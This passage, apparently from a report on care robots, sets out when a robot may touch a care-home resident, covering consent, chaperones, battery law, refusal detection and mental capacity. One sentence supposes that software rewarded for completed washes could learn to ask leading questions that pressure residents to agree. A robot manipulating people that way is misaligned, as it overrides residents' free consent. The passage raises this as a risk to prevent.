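Routine contact, such as a hand on an elbow, needs only an announcement and a chance to refuse, because being asked for permission every time would be exhausting. The evidence on whether people like announcements from robots is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that people were less happy to be touched when the robot spoke first. But *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) cites a later experiment in a similar mock hospital, in which people reported feeling more comfortable and safer when a humanoid robot called Pepper announced the contact. The table requires an announcement either way, because people cannot refuse a touch they don't know is coming.

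This row treats silence as permission, so a resident who is hard of hearing, or whose speech is slow after a stroke, may be touched before she can object. Staff should move routine contacts for such a resident to the body-care row, so that the robot waits for a yes.

In the body-care row, one yes covers a whole task if the robot has described it first: "I'd like to wash your arms and hands, and I'll lift your left arm for you." The GMC expects doctors to describe the steps of an examination before it begins. If they want to do something different, they must explain why and ask again. By the same reasoning, a person's yes to this request covers every stroke of the cloth on their arms but does not extend to their neck.

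The care-plan entry means that a professional has judged the task suitable for this resident and this robot. Caregivers seem to want at least that much control. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot, including one that helps patients into bed. They were generally positive, particularly about logistics and physically demanding work, but raised concerns about dependability and the need for human oversight. A care-plan entry provides light oversight, since nobody has to watch the task.

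Body-care also includes contact with some areas that professionals treat with more caution. University Hospitals of North Midlands NHS Trust's *Chaperoning* (2025), an English hospital policy, classes everything from below the collarbone to above the knee as "sensitive" and requires staff to offer a chaperone for examinations there. For contact with these areas, the table has the robot offer a carer's company, which the resident can decline with a single word. If all such contact were classed as intimate, a named carer would have to give approval every morning for a lift with an arm under the thighs.

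### Intimate contact

Much of the row for intimate contact comes from the GMC's guidance on examinations. Under it, doctors should explain why the examination is necessary and what it involves, tell the patient that she can stop it at any time, and offer a chaperone. During the examination they should watch for distress and check that she agrees to continue. They should help her undress only if she has asked or they have checked that she wants help, so pulling down a waistband before washing needs its own permission.

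Hospitals staff a daily wash differently from an examination, though. University Hospitals of North Midlands NHS Trust acknowledges that its staff give most day-to-day care without a chaperone, as part of a trusting relationship with the patient, although they must still offer one. Great Western Hospitals NHS FT's *Chaperone policy* (2026) also gives patients a right to a chaperone during "any care". North Midlands accepts unchaperoned care because of the relationship between the patient and a professional, who has training and will answer personally for misconduct. There is still a reason to require a named carer's approval when a robot washes someone, even though human carers do this alone, because the robot lacks both the relationship and the accountability, and the named carer supplies at least the accountability.

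Evidence from patients also supports requiring a separate yes. For *'How Should I Touch You?'*, O'Lynn and Krautscheid (2011) held four focus groups with 24 adults in the western United States about nurses touching private parts of the body. One woman described a nurse who came in, announced a bath, pulled back the blankets and washed her, including her genitals. The woman was angry because she had wanted the option of washing herself. Several other participants also said that staff should ask whether patients can wash themselves and, if so, let them.

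The stroke has left the resident with one good hand, so the robot should begin by offering her the cloth. It could steady her while she washes her own groin, which removes the most intimate contact from the plan. This is the simplest protection in the table, but a robot built to save time would probably skip it.

The focus groups provide limited evidence. Participants came from one university and two churches, their average age was 38, and only ten had ever received intimate touch from a nurse. People who have needed help every morning for years may care less about being asked, or they may care more because they have few other choices.

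### Whether a carer should be in the room

The hardest choice in the intimate row is whether the named carer should attend. The GMC expects a chaperone to notice distress and to raise concerns about the clinician's behaviour. NHS England adds that a chaperone can witness the patient's continuing consent. A robot has no sexual motives, which weakens one reason for having a witness, but people who can control the robot or see through its cameras may have such motives. Noticing distress matters more than usual, because a robot that can follow a care plan may still miss a grimace. An attending carer could also stop the robot if its arm malfunctioned.

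According to the North Midlands policy, a chaperone can compromise privacy for some patients, and privacy may be what makes a robot attractive. In *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023) asked 1,273 people in the United States to imagine living in a care facility. Some read about a human carer and others about a robot. Everyone rated, from 0 to 6, how comfortable they would feel with help with personal hygiene and with being brought a glass of water and encouraged to drink it.

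Overall, people preferred the human for both tasks. The preference was weaker for hygiene (a gap of 0.56 points) than for the drink (0.78), although the team had expected it to be stronger. The 114 participants who said they needed nursing care showed no significant preference for either carer. For the hygiene task, the team's regression model implies average ratings of about 4.8 with a human and 4.9 with a robot among those who needed care, compared with 3.8 and 3.2 among everyone else.

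Schönmann and colleagues suggest that being washed by another person can cause shame, and that a robot that does not judge may spare people some of it. They didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is conjecture. If they are right, a carer who watches from the bedside brings back much of the embarrassment the robot was supposed to remove. A resident who would rather not have a male carer wash her may gain little from a robot if the same man has to supervise it.

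The result should not carry too much weight. Participants read short descriptions, none of which compared a robot working alone with one supervised by a carer. A single yes-or-no question determined who counted as needing care. Of the 114 who answered yes, 84 were men, although most of the full sample were women, so the group does not look much like typical care home residents, and a few may have answered carelessly. With so few people, finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that none exists.

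This leaves a good case for letting the resident decide whether the carer stays beside her or waits outside the curtain, close enough to hear her and come in. A carer outside the curtain is not a chaperone in NHS England's sense, because chaperones must be inside any screened-off area to see what happens. The robot should tell the resident that keeping the carer outside gives her more privacy but leaves her without a witness.

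A camera may be the worst arrangement for someone who wants privacy, however convenient it looks. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study of a robot that used images to detect falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. If professionals disagree about this, a home should not assume that a resident who sends the carer out has agreed to a video link. The same question of consent applies to the robot's own cameras, even when nobody is watching live.

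Her choice should have two limits. The North Midlands trust makes a trained chaperone mandatory for intimate examinations when there is doubt about the patient's ability to understand or consent, and the same should apply to a robot's intimate contact. A carer should also attend until staff have seen this robot wash this resident safely several times, because the experiments on robot touch have not covered intimate areas. If she refuses a chaperone or carer in these cases, the robot should not go ahead, and a human carer can offer to wash her without anyone else present. Similarly, the GMC suggests that a doctor who wants a chaperone when the patient does not can refer the patient to a colleague willing to proceed without one.

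A chaperone's presence also has limits as a safeguard. *GP mythbuster 15*, from England's care regulator, the CQC, warns that a chaperone cannot fully guarantee proper conduct, and puts explanation, consent, respect and privacy ahead of having one. A carer in the room therefore cannot make up for a lack of consent. Patients are also not always told in advance that they can ask for a chaperone. A 2024 project on cervical screening found that a quarter of women had not been, according to Healthwatch's *Do you need a chaperone?* (2025). A robot can make the offer every time, but the offer doesn't help if no carer is free to come.

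Staffing will be a constraint. Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors, quotes a warning that NHS England's chaperone guidance will be difficult to apply in practice because so many consultations are one-on-one. A carer who attends a whole robotic wash is spared back strain but saves hardly any time. Homes that bought the robot to save time will be tempted to let carers approve washes from down the corridor without knowing how the resident is that morning. The named carer should therefore have seen the resident that day before approving anything.

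Waiting can also harm the resident. If she has soiled herself and the named carer is busy for 40 minutes, the delay damages her skin and her dignity. The robot is still not authorised to start alone, so it should call for any carer who can approve the wash or do it by hand. The home should count such delays, since frequent ones mean that it has too few staff for the way it uses the robot.

### How often the robot should ask

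Having to consent repeatedly could tire people. On an ordinary morning, the resident might have to say yes separately to the robot washing her arms, her groin and her buttocks, dressing her in a blouse, pulling clothes over her hips, and moving her to the wheelchair. Six answers a day come to 2,190 a year. The main concern is habit, because someone who has said yes 2,000 times may answer before the robot has finished its question. Time is a smaller concern, since six exchanges of ten seconds each would take only a minute.

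The table is stricter here than the rules for doctors. The GMC expects doctors to explain each step and check that the patient agrees to continue, but they need fresh permission only when the examination departs from what they described. A doctor or carer can see a patient stiffen as the cloth moves from the groin to the buttocks. Until a robot can read such signs reliably, asking before it moves to the next area is a reasonable substitute. O'Lynn and Krautscheid advise nurses to stop intimate touch and ask for feedback if they sense discomfort, but a robot cannot follow this advice if it fails to detect the discomfort.

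Some of the questions are avoidable. If the robot dresses a resident's lower body directly after washing it, she has to be uncovered only once, and a single explanation can cover both tasks even if she still answers separately for each area. If she finds the question about the second area tiresome, she could choose to have the robot announce the contact and pause instead. The choice should be hers because the home has an interest in faster washes. The robot should go back to asking after any refusal or sign of distress.

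The resident should not be able to waive the requirement that she say yes on each occasion. Saying yes takes one word, and without it the robot would be acting on an agreement from last month, whether or not she is willing today. Staff should not take a long run of yeses as proof that all is well, because a resident who had stopped listening would leave the same record as a contented one. They would learn more by asking her about the contact in a separate conversation, with the robot out of the room.

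### Comfort contact and the persuasive effect of touch

In the comfort row, the robot may touch the resident only if she asks or accepts its offer. This is stricter than ordinary human care. *Experience of Touch in Health Care* (2018), a synthesis of qualitative studies, found that health professionals expect to initiate touch themselves, and that touch is a way of exercising power as well as expressing care. Few people would want a nurse to ask for formal permission before taking a frightened patient's hand. The case for a stricter rule for robots rests partly on the objections to the reassuring wipe in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and partly on evidence that a robot's touch can influence what people agree to.

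Hoffmann and Krämer had 48 students talk to a Nao robot, less than 60 cm tall, which they presented as a student counsellor. A hidden operator controlled the robot. The students kept one hand on a box that supposedly measured their skin conductance but was only there to keep the hand within reach. For half of them, the robot leaned forward at four points in the conversation and patted the back of the hand three times. For the others, it made a similar movement without touching them. Nobody had told the students that the robot might touch them.

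During the third round of pats, the robot asked whether the student was interested in a business English course. Among those who gave a clear answer, 17 of 21 in the touched group said yes, compared with 10 of 21 in the other group. (The paper's figures of 63 and 37 per cent are each group's share of all the yes answers.) If the six people who gave vague answers are counted as not agreeing, the proportions become 17 of 24 and 10 of 24, which is still a substantial gap given that the robot only patted the student's hand a few times.

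The students who were touched also reported feeling somewhat better during the conversation, but they did not rate the robot as warmer or feel closer to it. This makes the effect on their answers more troubling, because people can correct for their liking of a salesman if they notice it, and these students gave little sign of a change in opinion that they could have noticed.

The effect may not be as strong in a care home. The request committed nobody to anything, the participants averaged 21 years of age, and touch did not significantly increase their willingness to help the experimenter pick up some papers afterwards. Hoffmann and Krämer also cite an experiment in which a robot's touch on the shoulder did not lead people to donate more money. They excluded one woman from their own analysis because she strongly avoided touch and her answers were far from the average. Excluding her may be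 defensible when estimating a typical response, but an authorisation rule has to protect people like her.

Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that robots could use touch to encourage people to exercise or take their medicine. Many nurses do something similar, and a resident who walks a little further because of a pat on the hand may be glad of it later. But the same pat could help to obtain her consent to a wash or a tablet that she would otherwise decline. A developer could also measure which pats most often lead people to agree and program every robot it sells to use them.

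The robot should therefore never add comfort touch while asking for something. If it is already holding her hand because she was upset, it should let go and wait a little before asking about the wash. If it is keeping her upright, it must hold on, but it can keep its grip still, without squeezing or stroking, and postpone any non-urgent question until she is sitting down. For the same reason, it should offer comfort separately from any task, and if she declines, it should not repeat the offer a minute later in different words.

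### Emergency contact and contact against refusal

O'Lynn and Krautscheid's participants strongly wanted control over intimate touch but agreed on an exception: "In an emergency, do whatever." Professional rules are narrower. NHS England accepts an intimate examination without a chaperone when the situation is life-threatening or time-critical. The North Midlands trust's stricter emergency-care rule requires that the situation be life-threatening, that speed be essential, and that the patient be unable to discuss consent. These rules concern the absence of a chaperone and don't settle when a robot may grab someone, but they show how hospitals keep an exception small, by tying it to urgency and requiring a record soon afterwards. The table follows them, so a robot that catches the resident as she falls may hold her until she is safe but may not go on to finish dressing her.

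When a person receiving care refuses a contact, the robot stops, just as the GMC requires doctors to stop an examination if the patient asks. The robot may not weigh the refusal against the care plan, even if the sheets are dirty. Whether anyone may continue depends on the person's capacity and on the law of restraint, and a human must judge how these apply at that moment. A carer who steps in will often find that the person objected to the robot or the cold cloth and is happy to be washed another way.

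### Service robots that work from a booking

A customer at a massage studio has no care plan and usually no carer, but the classes still apply. Massage is functional touch, and a back massage counts as body-care because it is neither brief nor light. Massage of the buttocks is intimate. The staff column changes. In place of a care plan, the operator has to ask about injuries and health conditions and decide which programmes are suitable for that customer.

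The booking can record which areas the client wants the robot to massage, how hard, and whether through clothes. It does not establish that she consents at the time of the session, since she may have booked a week earlier, or her husband may have bought the massage as a present. The robot should therefore confirm the areas with her at the start. *Caring touch as a bodily anchor for patients* describes a massage programme that human nursing staff ran for people who had been in road accidents. Patients could choose between oil massage on bare skin and a treatment without skin contact. All of them began with the massage, and a tenth later decided to try the other treatment, which suggests that preferences change.

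For intimate contact, the studio needs a trained member of staff who, like the named carer, approves the session and can reach the customer quickly. An unattended massage booth in an airport has nobody in that role, so it should not offer intimate contact, whatever the customer selects on the screen.

Commercial services also have a motive to use touch to persuade customers. Hoffmann and Krämer cite studies in which waitresses who briefly touched customers received larger tips, and others in which touch increased shopping time and impulse buying. A customer may find it hardest to refuse ten more minutes for a fee while a massage robot's hands are on her shoulders, so the robot should make the offer before the session starts or lift its hands first.

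A robot that guides people through a station or a hospital lobby has no booking, plan or other information about the person who walks up to it. It should stay within the routine row and offer its arm for people to take. If someone needs more support, it should call a member of staff.

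## Asking for consent and recognising refusal

In most classes, the robot may touch the resident only if she agrees, or at least doesn't refuse. It has to ask in a way that leaves her free to say no, and notice when she refuses, even if she doesn't use words. A mistake in either can upset her and put the home in legal trouble, because even a gentle touch without consent may be battery.

### Why an unwanted touch can be battery

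In England and Wales, battery is both a crime and a civil wrong. A person commits the crime by intentionally or recklessly applying unlawful force to someone else, as the High Court judge Steyn (2023) restated in *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions*. "Force" includes the slightest touch, and it is unlawful unless there is an excuse such as consent or self-defence. Some judges have also required hostility. Lord Goff doubted this in a House of Lords (1989) case about sterilising a woman who could not consent, because a surgeon who mistakenly believes his patient has agreed to an operation may act unlawfully without being hostile.

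The law makes an exception for contact that people generally accept in everyday life, such as jostling in a crowd, a handshake or a tap on the shoulder. Most care falls outside this exception. Lord Goff held that even treatment for minor ailments is not an everyday event of this kind, and the Welsh Government's *Guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2017) tells health staff to obtain valid consent before they provide personal care. A care home could not defend using a robot to wash someone without valid consent on the grounds that carers routinely wash people.

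Good intentions don't excuse the touch either. The facts of the 2023 case resemble walking guidance. A man found his partner drunk beside a busy road one evening, took her by the shoulders and moved her towards his car, although he knew she didn't want to go. When he let go, she fell. Magistrates convicted him of battery, and Steyn upheld the conviction because acting in her best interests did not entitle him to override her refusal. In an earlier case, a police officer had lawfully taken a drunk woman's arm to steady her on steep garden steps. Steyn distinguished that case because the officer had not acted against the woman's will. A robot's hand under the resident's elbow could resemble either case, depending on whether she wants it there.

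Even a very large benefit may not justify physical contact that a person has refused. Family Law Reports (2002) describe a patient with capacity who refused artificial ventilation, knowing that she would almost certainly die without it. The court declared that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully and awarded her damages. If it can be unlawful to keep someone alive against her wishes, it can also be unlawful to wash her against her wishes to prevent a rash. A similar rule applies in Australia, where NSW Health warns practitioners that treatment without consent can lead to legal action for assault and battery even if the patient is not harmed.

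None of these cases involved a robot, and nobody can prosecute one, so a court would have to decide who applied the force: the carer who sent the robot in, the home, or possibly the manufacturer. The Welsh Government notes that employers may be liable for what their staff do. In English criminal law, a person who honestly believes that someone consents lacks the necessary intent, even if the belief is unreasonable. Lord Goff's example of the surgeon suggests that an honest mistake is less of a defence in civil law. A home whose robot wrongly reports that a resident consented might therefore escape prosecution but still owe her compensation. If the home knew that the robot often missed refusals and kept using it, the case that it had been reckless would be much stronger.

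### Kinds of consent

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) adapts legal concepts of consent for robots. It describes five kinds of consent, the first of which has two forms, with examples that mostly concern waiters, nurses and taxi drivers. The table applies the same kinds to the resident, and its last column is part of the working scheme.

| Kind | Meaning | In the resident's care | Where the robot may rely on it |
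|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | She is willing and says so | "Yes, do my arms" | Every class that needs her agreement |
| Actual, inferred | She is willing and her conduct shows it | She holds out her arm towards the cloth | Routine; in other classes, only as an answer to a question |
| Apparent | She is unwilling, but an observer could reasonably think she consents | She lies still through a wash she dislikes | No class, though in routine contact the robot can't rule it out |
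| Presumed | She has not consented, but probably would if asked | The robot catches her as she falls | Emergency |
| Constructive | The law allows the act despite her objection | Staff hold her back from a smoke-filled corridor when she wants to fetch her handbag | No class |
| Reluctant | She agrees without really wanting it | "I suppose so", with her face to the wall | Routine; body-care after the robot has offered an alternative |

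Actual consent is a state of mind, and the resident's words and gestures are only evidence of it. This makes the first three rows hard to apply. A woman who lies still because she is content may look exactly like one who has given up, so the robot has to rely on apparent consent, and its designers can only choose how much evidence it needs. If the robot accepts silence as consent to a hand under the elbow, a few people who dislike the touch will put up with it. For a wash, the robot needs an answer, which people are less likely to give by accident.

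Apparent consent is useful mainly as a defence after the event, and it stops being one once the person doing the touching knows that the other person objects. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a man shakes a woman's hand after a meeting without knowing that she objects to being touched. His belief that she consents is reasonable, but it would not be if she had told him. Similarly, a care home can't defend touching a resident's face by claiming that she looked willing if its records show that she hates it.

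Inferred consent depends a good deal on custom. When a head waiter says "May I?" and a guest holds out his arms, the waiter may take his coat but may not search him. Neither man needs to mention the coat because both know what head waiters do at the door. A new resident doesn't know what a robot does at the bedside, so the robot should name the act it is asking about.

Sarathy and colleagues stress that the law sets a high burden for presumed consent, and a robot at the bedside can nearly always ask. Without that burden, a developer could stretch presumed consent to cover nearly all care, since most residents would agree to most washes if asked. The robot might not need to ask before lightly tapping the forearm of a deaf resident who hasn't noticed it. English law accepts a touch to attract attention, but persistently touching someone who is plainly ignoring the touch may go beyond what people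 generally accept. After two taps without a response, the robot should fetch someone.

Constructive consent is the most controversial kind because it disregards what the resident says. The robot should never rely on it, since only a human may decide to act against the resident's wishes.

Sarathy and colleagues argue that reluctance matters even when the consent may be enough in law. Their example is a passenter who says nothing while a taxi driver takes her through a part of town she associates with a past trauma. The driver may have a legal defence, but if he can see her looking away from the window, he ought to consider another route. When the resident says "I suppose so" to an arm wash, the robot should likewise offer to come back later or fetch a carer. For intimate or comfort contact, it should treat the answer as a no. The robot will sometimes mistake a willing answer for a reluctant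 one, because few people sound enthusiastic about an early-morning wash, so staff should record how the resident normally says yes.

### What a yes covers

Care robots record people as well as touching them, and paperwork about the recording can draw attention away from consent to touch. In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), the legal scholar Naomi Lintvedt argues that robotics research tends to emphasise the privacy of information, although a robot with a body also intrudes on "physical" privacy. A form that lets the home store camera images therefore doesn't let the robot wash a resident, and a resident's consent to a wash doesn't let the home keep the video. On a slide in *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction* (2022), Lintvedt asks, "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" Image storage and washing are different answers to the last part of that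 question.

Lintvedt's chapter also raises the more serious objection that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because their intentions and capabilities are difficult to understand. In many cases, people could give a simple yes or no without being truly informed and free. The working scheme depends on these simple answers.

A resident can understand the touch without understanding the robot. "A warm cloth on your left arm for two minutes" is about as clear from a robot as from a nurse. English law makes a related distinction. Agreement to the general nature of a treatment can be enough to prevent a battery, while a failure to explain its risks is usually a matter for the law of negligence. The resident's limited understanding of the robot matters more when it comes to risks. She can't judge how likely the robot's arm is to malfunction, and neither can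 most of her carers. Her consent can't make up for that, so the home has to assess the risk before the robot asks her anything.

### A request, step by step

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four people in their 70s and 80s about a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things. The participants often wanted the machine to check with them before it closed a drawer or moved, and to say what it would do and why. Four people are too few to represent older people in general, and the machines didn't touch them, but people who want a warning before a drawer closes would probably also want one before a robot touches them with a washcloth.

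For touch, a request could follow five steps.

1. Stand where the resident can see both arms, keep them still, say her name and wait until she looks.
2. Say who will touch her, where, with what, why and for how long.
3. Ask a question that she can answer with one word, and wait.
4. Check any answer that is unclear.
5. Begin slowly, and ask again before moving to a new area.

In the second step, "who" includes any remote operator. A resident who agrees to let a machine wash her has not agreed to let a stranger operate it, so the robot must tell her if a person is controlling its arms. "With what" covers every planned contact, including a forearm that would rest across her stomach.

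Ten seconds is a reasonable starting point for how long the robot should wait for an answer, but staff should adjust this by timing how long the person takes to answer questions from staff. If the person says nothing, the robot can ask once more in fewer words, in case they didn't hear. If they still say nothing, it should treat their silence as a no.

For the fourth step, Sarathy and colleagues give a useful list of answers other than yes and no. A person may withhold consent for now ("not yet"), withdraw it after giving it, or attach a condition ("only if the water's warm"). If the robot can't meet the condition, it has no consent. After a stroke, some people have aphasia, an impairment of language, and say "yes" when they mean "no". Their spoken yes should count only if they also give a second sign they have agreed on with staff, such as a thumbs-up.

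The resident's morning wash might go like this. The robot stops on her stronger side, says good morning and her name, and waits until she turns her head. Then it says, "I'd like to wash your arms with this warm cloth, to get them clean. I'll lift the left one for you. It takes four minutes. Is that all right?" She says "Mm." The robot asks, "Was that a yes?" She says yes and holds out her right arm, so the robot starts with that one.

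When both arms are dry, the robot puts the cloth down and takes its hands off the resident. "Your arms are done. Next is between your legs. Would you like to do that yourself? I can pass you the cloth and hold you steady." She shakes her head. "Denise has said I can do it today, and she's just outside the curtain. Would you like her in here? You'd have more privacy without her, but nobody would be watching me." The resident says no, leave Denise there.

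"Then I'd fold the blanket down to your knees and wash between your legs with a fresh cloth," the robot says. "It takes two minutes, and you can stop me at any time. Shall I?" She sighs and says, "Go on, then." Because she sighed, the robot checks: "I can wait, or Denise can do it instead." She answers, "No, you do it," and the robot begins.

Afterwards, the robot covers her with the blanket and says, "The next step is to roll you onto your right side and wash your bottom. That takes two minutes, and you won't be able to see my hands. Is that all right?" This time she says, "Not yet." It replies, "I'll wait. Tell me when you're ready, or I can ask Denise to come in," and leaves the blanket where it is.

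The exchange is slow, and on the two-hundredth morning much of it will be tedious. She could shorten it by telling staff where she normally wants Denise to wait, as long as she can change her mind on any day. Lintvedt's slides quote Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar writing about data protection, who warned against collecting consent in "a mechanical or a perfunctory manner". This will be hard to avoid if a robot recites the same sentences every day. It helps if the request tells her something she needs to know that morning, such as which way the robot will roll her.

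### Warnings that make a touch less welcome

Announcing a touch can make it less welcome, as it seems to have done for participants in the Cody study. The warning can give a nervous person several seconds to dread the touch, and can suggest there is something to worry about, as when a nurse says "sharp scratch" before an injection.

This doesn't justify leaving out the announcement. Everyone in that experiment was touched, so the results can't show how much an announcement matters to someone who would have refused.

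Some of the burden of being asked may be avoidable. The robot can speak at normal conversational volume while its arms are still, and reach only after the resident has answered. A resident who finds the full description irritating could choose a shorter one, such as "Arms now?", which still asks for her consent.

### Showing where the touch will land

Spoken warnings can also be vague, since "your arm" could mean anywhere from the wrist to the shoulder. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual alternative in which the robot's surface acts as a screen. The part of the robot that is about to make contact shows a live, outlined picture of the body part it will touch, as if in a mirror. A portrait beside the picture indicates whether the robot or the person should start the touch.

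The team tested the idea in virtual reality with 12 people aged 22 to 31. A simulated humanoid indicated a touch involving the palm, forearm or upper arm on either side, and participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they understood. They then said which body parts would meet and who would start. The robot always stopped before contact. It showed the mirror image while standing still in one condition and while moving in another, and in the third it used only gestures and gaze.

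| Signal | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image before moving | 96.86% | 2.29 seconds |
| Mirror image while moving | 94.10% | 2.93 seconds |
| Gesture and gaze | 81.93% | 5.12 seconds |

Each participant gave 24 answers per condition, or 288 in all, so the percentages correspond to about 9, 17 and 52 mistakes. With gesture and gaze, people had particular trouble telling which of two neighbouring body parts the robot meant to touch. Part of the difference in speed is unsurprising, because people cannot read a gesture until the robot's arm has moved.

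Wagmann and colleagues didn't compare the mirror image with speech, so their experiment doesn't show whether the image works better than saying "your left forearm". It also measured whether people understood the robot, not whether they wanted the touch. Two of the 12 participants still preferred gesture and gaze, which several participants found more natural, and one said the mirror image made the robot seem more like a machine giving instructions than a co-worker.

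The team acknowledges that older and visually impaired people may have difficulty with the display, and that it still needs testing on a real robot. A resident lying on her side with the robot behind her wouldn't see it. During intimate contact, anyone who walked in would also see a live picture of her groin on the robot's arm. A drawing of a body with the area shaded, on a small screen facing her, would be more discreet. Either display should supplement the spoken request, since she may have her eyes closed.

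### How refusal looks and sounds

Sarathy and colleagues treat the detection of consent as an open research question and give no error rates. But some refusals ought to be easy to detect. If the resident says "no" or "stop", shakes her head, pushes the cloth away or pulls her arm back, she has refused and the robot must stop. It shouldn't ask whether she is sure, because that would treat her refusal as open to negotiation.

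Speech recognition is less reliable when a stroke has slurred a person's speech or when water is running, so the robot should pause whenever the person says something during contact that it can't make out. Lee and colleagues recommend testing systems for errors across different bodies and speech patterns, and adding other inputs, such as buttons. A large stop button under the person's good hand would be cheap and would work even if the microphone failed.

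Other signs are ambiguous. "That's cold" may mean only that she wants a warmer cloth. Stiffening can be a sign of fear or pain, but after a stroke many people have spasticity, which makes muscles tighten involuntarily. The resident's weak arm may therefore resist the robot even when she is happy to continue, and she may be unable to pull it away if she wants to stop. Staff should record how that arm normally feels when they move it, and the robot should give more weight to her facial expression and the movements of her stronger side.

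Silence during contact can be ambiguous too. If a resident who usually chats goes quiet halfway through a wash, she may be drowsy or may have frozen. In ambiguous cases, the robot should pause, keep still and ask once whether to continue. It should stop unless she says yes.

### Missed refusals and needless stops

A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer refusals but wrongly stops more contacts that the resident accepts. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 contacts, and the resident refuses 50 of them. Detector A misses 5 of the refusals and wrongly stops 95 of the accepted contacts. Detector B misses only 1 refusal but wrongly stops 285 accepted contacts.

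| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals missed | 5 | 1 |
| Needless stops | 95 | 285 |
| Share of all stops that are needless | 68% | 85% |

If the resident has six contacts a morning, 1,000 contacts take about five and a half months. Detector A would then stop needlessly about four times a week and detector B about twelve times. If every stop summoned a carer, staff would soon start to ignore B, so the robot should first respond to a doubtful sign by pausing and asking a question.

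Compared with A, detector B prevents four missed refusals but causes 190 more needless stops, or 47.5 for each refusal. B is therefore better where one missed refusal is worse than about 48 needless stops. This is true of intimate contact if the home judges an unauthorised touch to be as bad as 99 needless interruptions, the ratio used to set the 1 per cent threshold for classifying contacts. Comfort contact should also use B, because stopping it unnecessarily does little harm. Detector A suits routine contact and most body-care. During a lift, a needless stop can itself be dangerous once the resident's weight is off the bed, so the robot should check most carefully for refusal before it raises her.

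The balance also depends on how often she refuses. If *r* is the share of contacts that she refuses, the number of extra needless stops for each additional refusal caught is

0.20 × (1 − *r*) / (0.08 × *r*)

because B wrongly stops 20 percentage points more of the accepted contacts and catches 8 points more of the refusals. When she refuses 20 per cent of contacts, the figure is 10, and when she refuses 1 per cent, it is about 248. At a ratio of 99, B is therefore worth using only if she refuses more than about 2.5 per cent.

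A home could misuse this result because it sees only the refusals that the robot detects. Few recorded refusals would seem to justify a less sensitive detector, which would record even fewer. Intimate contact should therefore keep the more sensitive detector even when the records show few refusals.

Adding a different sensor may help more than making one detector more sensitive. Suppose one detector listens to her speech, another measures how hard she pushes against the robot's arm, each performs as well as A, and their errors are independent. A robot that stops when either detector signals a refusal would miss 1 per cent of refusals and wrongly stop 19 per cent of accepted contacts. Both rates are lower than B's. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a frightened woman who freezes will neither speak nor push.

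All of these error rates are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. Volunteers who act out a refusal may be much clearer about it than a tired resident who doesn't want to make a fuss. Only she knows which contacts she didn't want, and she may not remember them all by the afternoon.

### Pressure to say yes

Even an error-free detector could not show whether a person felt free to refuse. Shropshire Community Health NHS Trust, an English health provider, states in its guidance that valid consent must be voluntary and given without duress. The caregivers surveyed by Londoño and colleagues also linked the acceptable use of care robots to informed consent and to people's freedom to decide whether to use one.

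The resident depends on help to get washed, which limits her freedom to refuse the robot. If no human carer can come before noon, she has to choose between the robot and staying in a wet nightdress. The robot should tell her what the alternative is and how long she would have to wait for it ("Denise can do it at half past nine"), without exaggerating the wait. The home can check whether residents have a real choice by comparing how long they wait for care after refusing the robot with how long they wait when no robot is available. If the wait after a refusal is much longer, some residents are probably accepting the robot to avoid the wait.

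She may also be afraid of losing care. A resident who sees the robot recording her answers could reasonably wonder whether ten refusals will mark her as difficult, or lead the home to say it can't meet her needs. Before the robot's first visit, staff should tell her that refusing it will not reduce her care, and the home must make sure this is true. The robot's wording also matters, because "I'll have to report that you refused" sounds like a threat. If it says "I'll ask Denise to come and see what you'd like" instead, staff still learn that she refused.

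Repeated asking can turn a resident's refusal into a yes without changing what she wants. Suppose she has a one-in-five chance of giving in each time she is asked, just to end the conversation. If the robot asks five times, the chance that she gives in at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A human carer gets tired or embarrassed after the third attempt, but a robot could ask every five minutes all day.

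Asking again is sometimes right. Good carers often come back an hour after a resident was cross and find that she is glad of a wash. The scheme therefore lets a person decide whether the robot should ask again. After a clear no, the robot doesn't raise that contact again unless the resident does, or a carer who has spoken to her sends it back. After "not yet", it may return once, at a time she has chosen. A request from a second robot counts as asking again.

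Leading questions, such as "You want to be nice and clean for your daughter, don't you?", also make it hard to refuse. If a developer rewards the software for completed washes, it might learn to ask such questions even though nobody wrote them. Care homes should therefore not judge a robot by how often residents agree to its requests.

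## People who cannot consent or whose capacity varies

A resident's yes counts as consent only if she understands what she is agreeing to. Dementia, an infection or a stroke can take away that understanding temporarily or permanently, but she will still need washing. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs who may then decide for her, and how.

### Capacity for one decision at one time

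Under the Act, carers must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. She lacks it if, at the time of the decision, an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. She needs to retain the information only briefly, so a woman who has forgotten by lunch that she agreed to an arm wash may still have had capacity when she agreed. An unwise decision, such as refusing a wash that everybody else thinks she needs, doesn't prove that she lacks capacity.

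The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no, or not deciding. An arm wash requires little understanding, since the worst result of refusing is a dirty arm. For the move to the wheelchair, the resident has to understand that the robot will hold her off the ground, and that staying in bed all day could give her pressure sores. She may therefore have capacity to decide about the wash but not about the move ten minutes later.

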